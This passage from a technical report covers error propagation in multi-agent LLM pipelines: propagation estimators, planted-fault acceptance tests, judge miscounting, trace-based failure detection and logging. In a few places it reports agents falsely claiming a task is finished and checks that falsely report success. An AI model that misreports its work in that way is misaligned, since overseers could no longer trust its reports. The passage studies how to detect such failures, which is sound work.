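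REPA uses these scores to estimate how changes in earlier outputs affect each agent's input, and how a change in that input affects the agent's output. It then combines the estimates in the order the agents run. In a simplified, invented example with one kind of error, an input changes by 0.5, the first agent passes on 80% of the change, and the second passes on 40% of what it receives. The predicted change at the end is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. REPA itself uses matrices because one kind of error can turn into another.

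Yu and colleagues compared REPA with a direct regression from the starting error to the final change, which ignores the steps in between. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for the regression. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the test conditions correctly. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. REPA is therefore better suited to finding the most vulnerable arrangement than to forecasting how many records will be wrong. It also predicts changes in content, which may not make the final answer wrong.

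*From Local Errors to System Failures* also includes a test of repair. The researchers disabled some of the agents' roles, which lowered accuracy to about 0.17, and then let each method choose one agent to restore. REPA's choice raised accuracy to 0.31, close to the intact teams' 0.32. It also did better than choosing the agent whose output had changed most, because that agent may only be passing on another agent's error. In the contract chain, for example, the budget might show the largest error even though the end date is what needs repair.

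*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), a method that uses a finished run to estimate the chance that each agent's answer is wrong. It starts with a score for the agent's own answer and adjusts it for every message the agent received. Each message has two possible effects, one if the sender was right and one if the sender was wrong, and the method weights them by the sender's estimated risk.

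The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an error. In an example with invented figures, the second worker in the contract chain starts with a score of −2, or a 12% risk. The message from worker 7 would change that score by −1 if worker 7 was right and by +2 if it was wrong. If worker 7 has a 10% risk, the adjustment is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, and the second worker's risk falls to 6%. If worker 7 has an 80% risk, the adjustment is +1.4, and the second worker's risk rises to 35%. A wrong sender can also lower the receiver's risk, for instance when the receiver spots and corrects the mistake.

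In teams of four small Qwen3 models, IE-Prop ranked final answers by risk with an AUROC about 0.05 higher than a method that looked only at the last agent's text. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one, so 0.5 is guessing. In chains, following the risk back through several agents instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. The gain is real but small, and 0.655 is too low to decide which outputs to trust. The method also needs training runs with known answers. For the contracts, recording which document and which earlier value each result used would be simpler and more exact.

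### When a manager stops errors and when it spreads them

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a manager dampens errors, while Xie and colleagues' results show one spreading them to every agent. Both findings can hold if the manager filters out workers' errors but passes its own mistakes down. Results differ more sharply on how well this filtering works. A false input to one agent lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points in Yu and colleagues' workflows. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, a single reply from the wrong context lowered them by 6 to 79 points.

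The difference probably comes from what else the manager could see. In Yu and colleagues' test, the other agents had correct versions of the same input, so good information could outweigh the bad. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, the faulty reply came from the agent that held the needed fact. The contract manager is in a similar position to the one in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, because only worker 7 has read contract 32, and "30 June 2029" is an ordinary end date. A manager doesn't help with such an error unless it compares the date with the contract or with a second reading, and a second reading by a copy of the same model may repeat the mistake.

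Studies of chains also conflict. Jamshidi and colleagues found that the next model corrected about a third of the claims, while Xie and colleagues' fitted curves imply that agents dropped the false statement in at most 2.5% of rounds. The first study used errors that arose naturally in answers about familiar subjects. The second planted a plausible statement about the project itself, which other agents had less reason to doubt. The second study also counted the agents that relied on the statement but didn't measure how much worse their work became. A misread contract date is more like the planted statement than like a mistake about photosynthesis, so the company can't count on later workers to correct it.

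### Where a check does most good

The brief and its definitions should be checked first, because every worker receives them. They also take the least work to check, since the hypothetical brief is 1,500 tokens long, compared with 1.6 million for the contracts.

In a chain, the best place for a check is directly after the first value that later steps use. Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds an error had affected before it was corrected. The average was 1.0 for a correction at the second message, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. Correcting contract 32's end date before the second worker starts changes only one field, whereas correcting it after the fourth worker has finished also means redoing the notice deadline, the review date and the budget. Passing the quoted clause along with the date gives each later worker a chance to catch an error that the first check missed.

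To check a conclusion, the company can look for the records that could make it false. The conclusion "No large contract ends in 2027" depends on the end dates of all the large contracts. If there are 12, a verifier can reread them using 96,000 tokens. Rereading only the contracts that the table lists under 2027 would miss contract 32, which the table wrongly lists under 2029.

In a plain list, checking one row catches errors only in that row, so the company can spend its checking budget on the contracts where a wrong value would cost it most.

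## Testing a pipeline before relying on it

The repair calculations assumed that a verifier detects 60% of bad batches. A company can measure the real figure by planting errors in its own pipeline and counting how many the verifier detects.

### An acceptance test

For the invented contracts, the test could have six steps:

1. Two people separately read 40 contracts and settle any differences, which gives the company a set of known answers. The set includes amendments, an odd template, a contract without a notice clause and a bad scan. It leaves out any contract that helped shape the brief.
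2. The pipeline processes the set at least twice with nothing planted, and the company compares the results with the known answers.
3. A program plants one fault at a time in a record that the clean runs got right.
4. The company confirms in the log that the fault took effect.
5. It notes whether the checks caught the fault, whether a repair fixed it, and whether it reached the final table unseen. It also counts the correct records that the checks rejected.
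6. It repeats the test after any change to the model, the brief, the schema or a check.

*From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, also plants faults only where the original run had none, since a natural error could otherwise be mistaken for a planted one. A planted fault may not affect the output, for example when a retry replaces the damaged record, and such cases should be counted separately.

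Some planted faults never take effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted one fault per run in the tools that six models used for tasks such as booking travel. When the fault was a missing tool, it took effect in only 71% of runs. In the other 29%, which Kraishan left out of the results, the agent never called that tool.

The clean runs need repeating because agents vary from run to run. In Kraishan's study, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a planted timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time, which would look like serious damage without that baseline. Only the missing tool clearly did harm, lowering the match rate to 39.9%.

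The table shows one way to plant each failure from the opening list, with invented results for 20 faults of each kind.

| Failure | How to plant it | Caught | Repaired | Passed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comes back | Replace the worker's reply with an empty value | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Unusable output | Cut a record off in the middle | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Missing record | Delete one of the five records | 20 | 19 | 0 |
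| Wrong value | Change 90 days to 30 and quote the clause on breach | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Spoiled merge | Drop a record or join two suppliers after the last check on the batch | 17 | 15 | 3 |

The total of 82 out of 100 is a poor measure of the pipeline, because it would rise if the company planted more empty replies. The low figure for wrong values matters more. Real agents have a similar weakness. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups by altering the replies from their tools. The set-ups passed about nine in ten tests in which the tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those in which the reply contained bad data.

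Planting a fault also shows whether a check works at all. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. For months, 67 of its checks ran an empty piece of code and reported success. Wu discovered this only when a planted fault failed to set off a new check.

A planted-fault test covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time would not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, the failure was of a kind that no check was designed to catch. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. The company should therefore add each new failure it finds in live use to the test.

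### Measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Missing-item rate | Items with neither a record nor an entry on the unresolved list, divided by items sent |
| Undetected-error rate | Wrong records that passed every check, divided by accepted records |
| Repair success | Faulty records that were right after repair, divided by faulty records that the checks caught |
| False-alarm rate | Correct records that a check rejected, divided by all correct records |
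| Cost per accepted item | All tokens, including checks and failed attempts, divided by accepted records |

In the invented results, the repair success rate is 76 of 82, or 93%. The undetected-error rate has to be estimated from the clean runs, because the company chooses how many faults to plant in the other runs. If the 1.2 wrong records expected in a run of 200 are all wrong values, and the checks catch a quarter of them, an average of 0.9 wrong records per run will go undetected.

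The token count should include checking. In the earlier example, the workers, verifiers and two repair rounds use about 3.4 million tokens. If the company accepts 198 records, that is about 17,000 tokens per accepted record, roughly twice the length of a contract.

### How many cases are enough

A different set of 100 faults would give a somewhat different count, so the company needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true detection rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result. For 82 of 100, these are the values that satisfy

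|0.82 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

The square root is the typical random variation in a result from 100 cases, and 95% of results fall within 1.96 times that amount. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 73% to 88%. For the wrong values alone, 5 of 20, the range is 11% to 47%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many planted faults.

A result of zero errors needs a different calculation. Suppose the company checks 300 independently sampled outputs and finds no error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

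p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a pipeline's error rate is 1%, about 95% of 300-case samples will contain at least one error. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A perfect score on the 40 test contracts is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 7%. As calculated in the opening section, a 95% chance of a clean run requires workers that fail about once in 780 batches. Showing that workers are this reliable would take about 2,300 independent batches without a failure.

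Records from one worker are not independent samples. Worker 7 reads all five of its contracts in one context, so a misread definition or a faulty file tool can spoil all five. If 60 workers return 300 records, the company has fewer than 300 separate pieces of evidence. The formula for the effective number of votes applies here too. With a correlation of 0.39 between records in a batch, five records count as

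5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) ≈ 1.95

The 300 records then count as about 117 independent records, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. If every batch were entirely right or entirely wrong, they would count as 60, and the bound would be 4.9%. Checking one record from each of 300 batches avoids this correlation within batches, although errors could still be correlated across batches because all the workers share a model and a brief.

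In Kraishan's results, agents detected a plausible wrong value in 58.8% of 374 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give an uncertainty range of 54–64%. But they came from only 24 tasks, and allowing for that widens the range to 46–71%.

### When the judge miscounts

Code can compare a notice period with the known answer, but a written summary may need a model as judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how such a judge can reverse a conclusion. The first version, from June 2026, reported that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents could read all of one another's outputs, which Rodrigues took as a sign of wrong information spreading through the team. The current version, which adds a re-score from October and further runs from November, withdraws that claim.

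Rodrigues planted three errors in a system where a planner, a booking agent and an advisor wrote travel plans together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport and told it to repeat them in every update. The advisor had weather for the wrong month, and the planner's data covered only part of the trip. The judge compared each output with six facts and flagged anything incompatible with them. If the planner pointed out that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted that correct report as an error.

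The June runs kept only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them. Rodrigues instead used 1,832 saved outputs from a later, unpublished version with the same kind of judge. Three models from different companies labelled each output by whether it stated a wrong value as its own or reported it as somebody else's. The table shows the average share of facts with each label for teams running Claude Haiku 4.5.

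| Score | Agents exchange no messages | Agents read all outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges: any mention of a wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges: reported as another source's value | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges: stated as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last difference has a 95% interval of −0.046 to +0.004, so the data show no increase in errors that agents made themselves. Of the 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city.

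Two proportions explain the size of the false increase. The teammates wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If every teammate merely mentioned both facts, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, which is close to the measured contribution of 0.204.

The correction has limits. Only ten of the re-scored Haiku runs let agents read all outputs, and no human has yet checked the new labels. With Llama agents, teammates did adopt the wrong city in two of 40 outputs. In 40 new runs per arrangement, judged by Claude models, the difference between arrangements was −0.051 when two judges had to agree and +0.016 when either was enough. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents could read everything, errors they stated as their own fell from 0.156 to 0.018, in 16 runs per arrangement.

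A company that used the original score to choose between designs would have favoured agents that don't report conflicts. In the contract pipeline, worker 7 might write, "Clause 9 says 30 days, but document 112 changes this to 90." A judge that flags every wrong number would penalise that sentence. The known-answer set should therefore include some correct reports of another document's error, and the company should count how many the judge flags. It should also keep the full outputs so that it can rescore them if the judge turns out to be wrong.

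### Finding silent failures in traces

A pipeline in live use has no known answers to check against, but each run leaves a trace, the record of its model calls, tool calls and messages. Several groups have tried to detect silent failures from traces alone. Such failures are common enough to matter. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces of agents doing security-related work. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in messages between agents and found that 20.7% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

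*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the database shows otherwise. Five models judged customer-service traces, using several prompts. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a trace as successful if its closing message was confident. A small detector trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, and a similar one trained on sequences of app commands reached 0.95 on a different set of tasks.

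If people could review only 10% of the customer-service runs, the detector would flag runs containing 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the detector's flags would be false alarms in this set, where about 7% of runs had a false claim. If the rate were 1% and the detector worked equally well, only about one flag in eight would be right. The detector also needs separate training for each subject, because its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks.

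Omissions are harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested detection methods on runs where most failures were cases of stopping too early. A method that compares the model's internal states with those from successful runs had an AUROC of 0.787, but hosted models rarely expose those states. Counting steps scored 0.716, and a model acting as judge scored 0.433. When the researchers excluded failures with a tool error, the internal-state method fell to 0.624.

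Reported figures are much higher for an easier task. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, report accuracies of 98% and 95% on two sets of traces. They labelled a run abnormal if it left the expected path, logged an error, or called any agent or tool more than once, so worker 7's run would be abnormal if it opened five files with the same tool. The paper lists missing details among silent failures, but its labels don't cover them, so a run that skipped contract 34 would otherwise count as normal.

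Identifying the cause of a failure is even harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault and asked models to name the one in each trace. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of cases. Its top three guesses included the correct fault in 24 of the 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only four of the 25 where an output had been corrupted.

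These methods can help a person choose which runs to read. For the contracts, the company should use a trace detector only for failures that reconciliation and its other direct checks can't detect. People also need to read some of the finished tables. In Wu's system, which had 4,286 automated tests, people reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures. That share partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that a test caught early never became an incident.

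### What to log

This invented entry covers worker 7's second attempt:

```json
{
  "run": "2026-12-04-a",
  "worker": 7,
  "attempt": 2,
  "retry_reason": "server error: daily quota used up",
  "sent": [31, 32, 33, 34, 35],
  "returned": [31, 32, 33, 35],
  "versions": {"model": "2026-11-18", "brief": 6, "schema": 3, "checks": 11},
  "checks_finished": ["schema", "quotes", "reconciliation"],
  "unresolved": [34],
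  "tokens": 42300,
  "seconds": 118
}
```

The two lists of numbers in the log let anyone repeat the reconciliation later. The model and brief versions show whether a rise in errors began with a new model or a new brief. The list of finished checks reveals any check that crashed. The log should also point to the full output and the exact file the worker read.

A retry should be based on the original error. In Wu's system, a daily summary failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was a used-up quota, but each program that passed the error on had removed some of the detail.

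Error messages also need a channel separate from the data. One of Wu's programs wrote its errors into the same stream as its results. A model then received a page of error codes instead of research notes and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a normal report. A one-line change sent the errors elsewhere.

Logs can be too long to use. The traces in Zhang and colleagues' study had a median length of about 108,000 tokens. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed faults about as well from condensed traces as from full ones, at roughly an eighth of the cost. The condensed traces had one line per step, with its status, duration, output size and a short preview.

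### Stopping with a partial result

Besides the cap on repair rounds, a run needs a deadline and a token budget, and part of each should be reserved for the merge. If the deadline is 30 minutes, the manager might stop launching workers after 20 minutes and start merging the outputs that have passed the checks after 25 minutes. The coding run that lost 18 of its 20 workers had no such reserve.

The manager should pause earlier if the failures seem to have a common cause. Suppose five of the first 16 workers return nothing. If each worker had an independent 3% chance of failing, five or more would fail in about one run in 12,000. A common cause, such as an expired password or a used-up quota, is far more likely, and sending out the other 24 batches would probably waste them.

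When a run stops early, code should write the account of what is missing, using the reconciliation and the log. A model could leave something out. An invented notice for the top of the contract table might read:

> This is a partial result, and all totals cover 193 of the 200 contracts. Contracts 34 and 118 are unreadable scans. Nobody has read contracts 56 to 60, because worker 12 reached the deadline. The list of contracts ending this quarter may be incomplete. In the last test, the checks caught 5 of 20 planted wrong values.

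The notice lists the contracts, so a person can read those seven instead of searching through 200. It separates contracts that a worker tried and failed to read from those that no worker finished, because only the second group is likely to succeed on a simple rerun.

The file itself needs a field such as `"status": "partial"`, because the next program won't read the notice. Code should set that field by comparing the accepted and expected contract numbers. One of Wu's jobs always recorded that its model call had succeeded, even when the call had failed and a fallback had filled the report with leftover headings. Nobody noticed the failures for weeks because the reports looked plausible.
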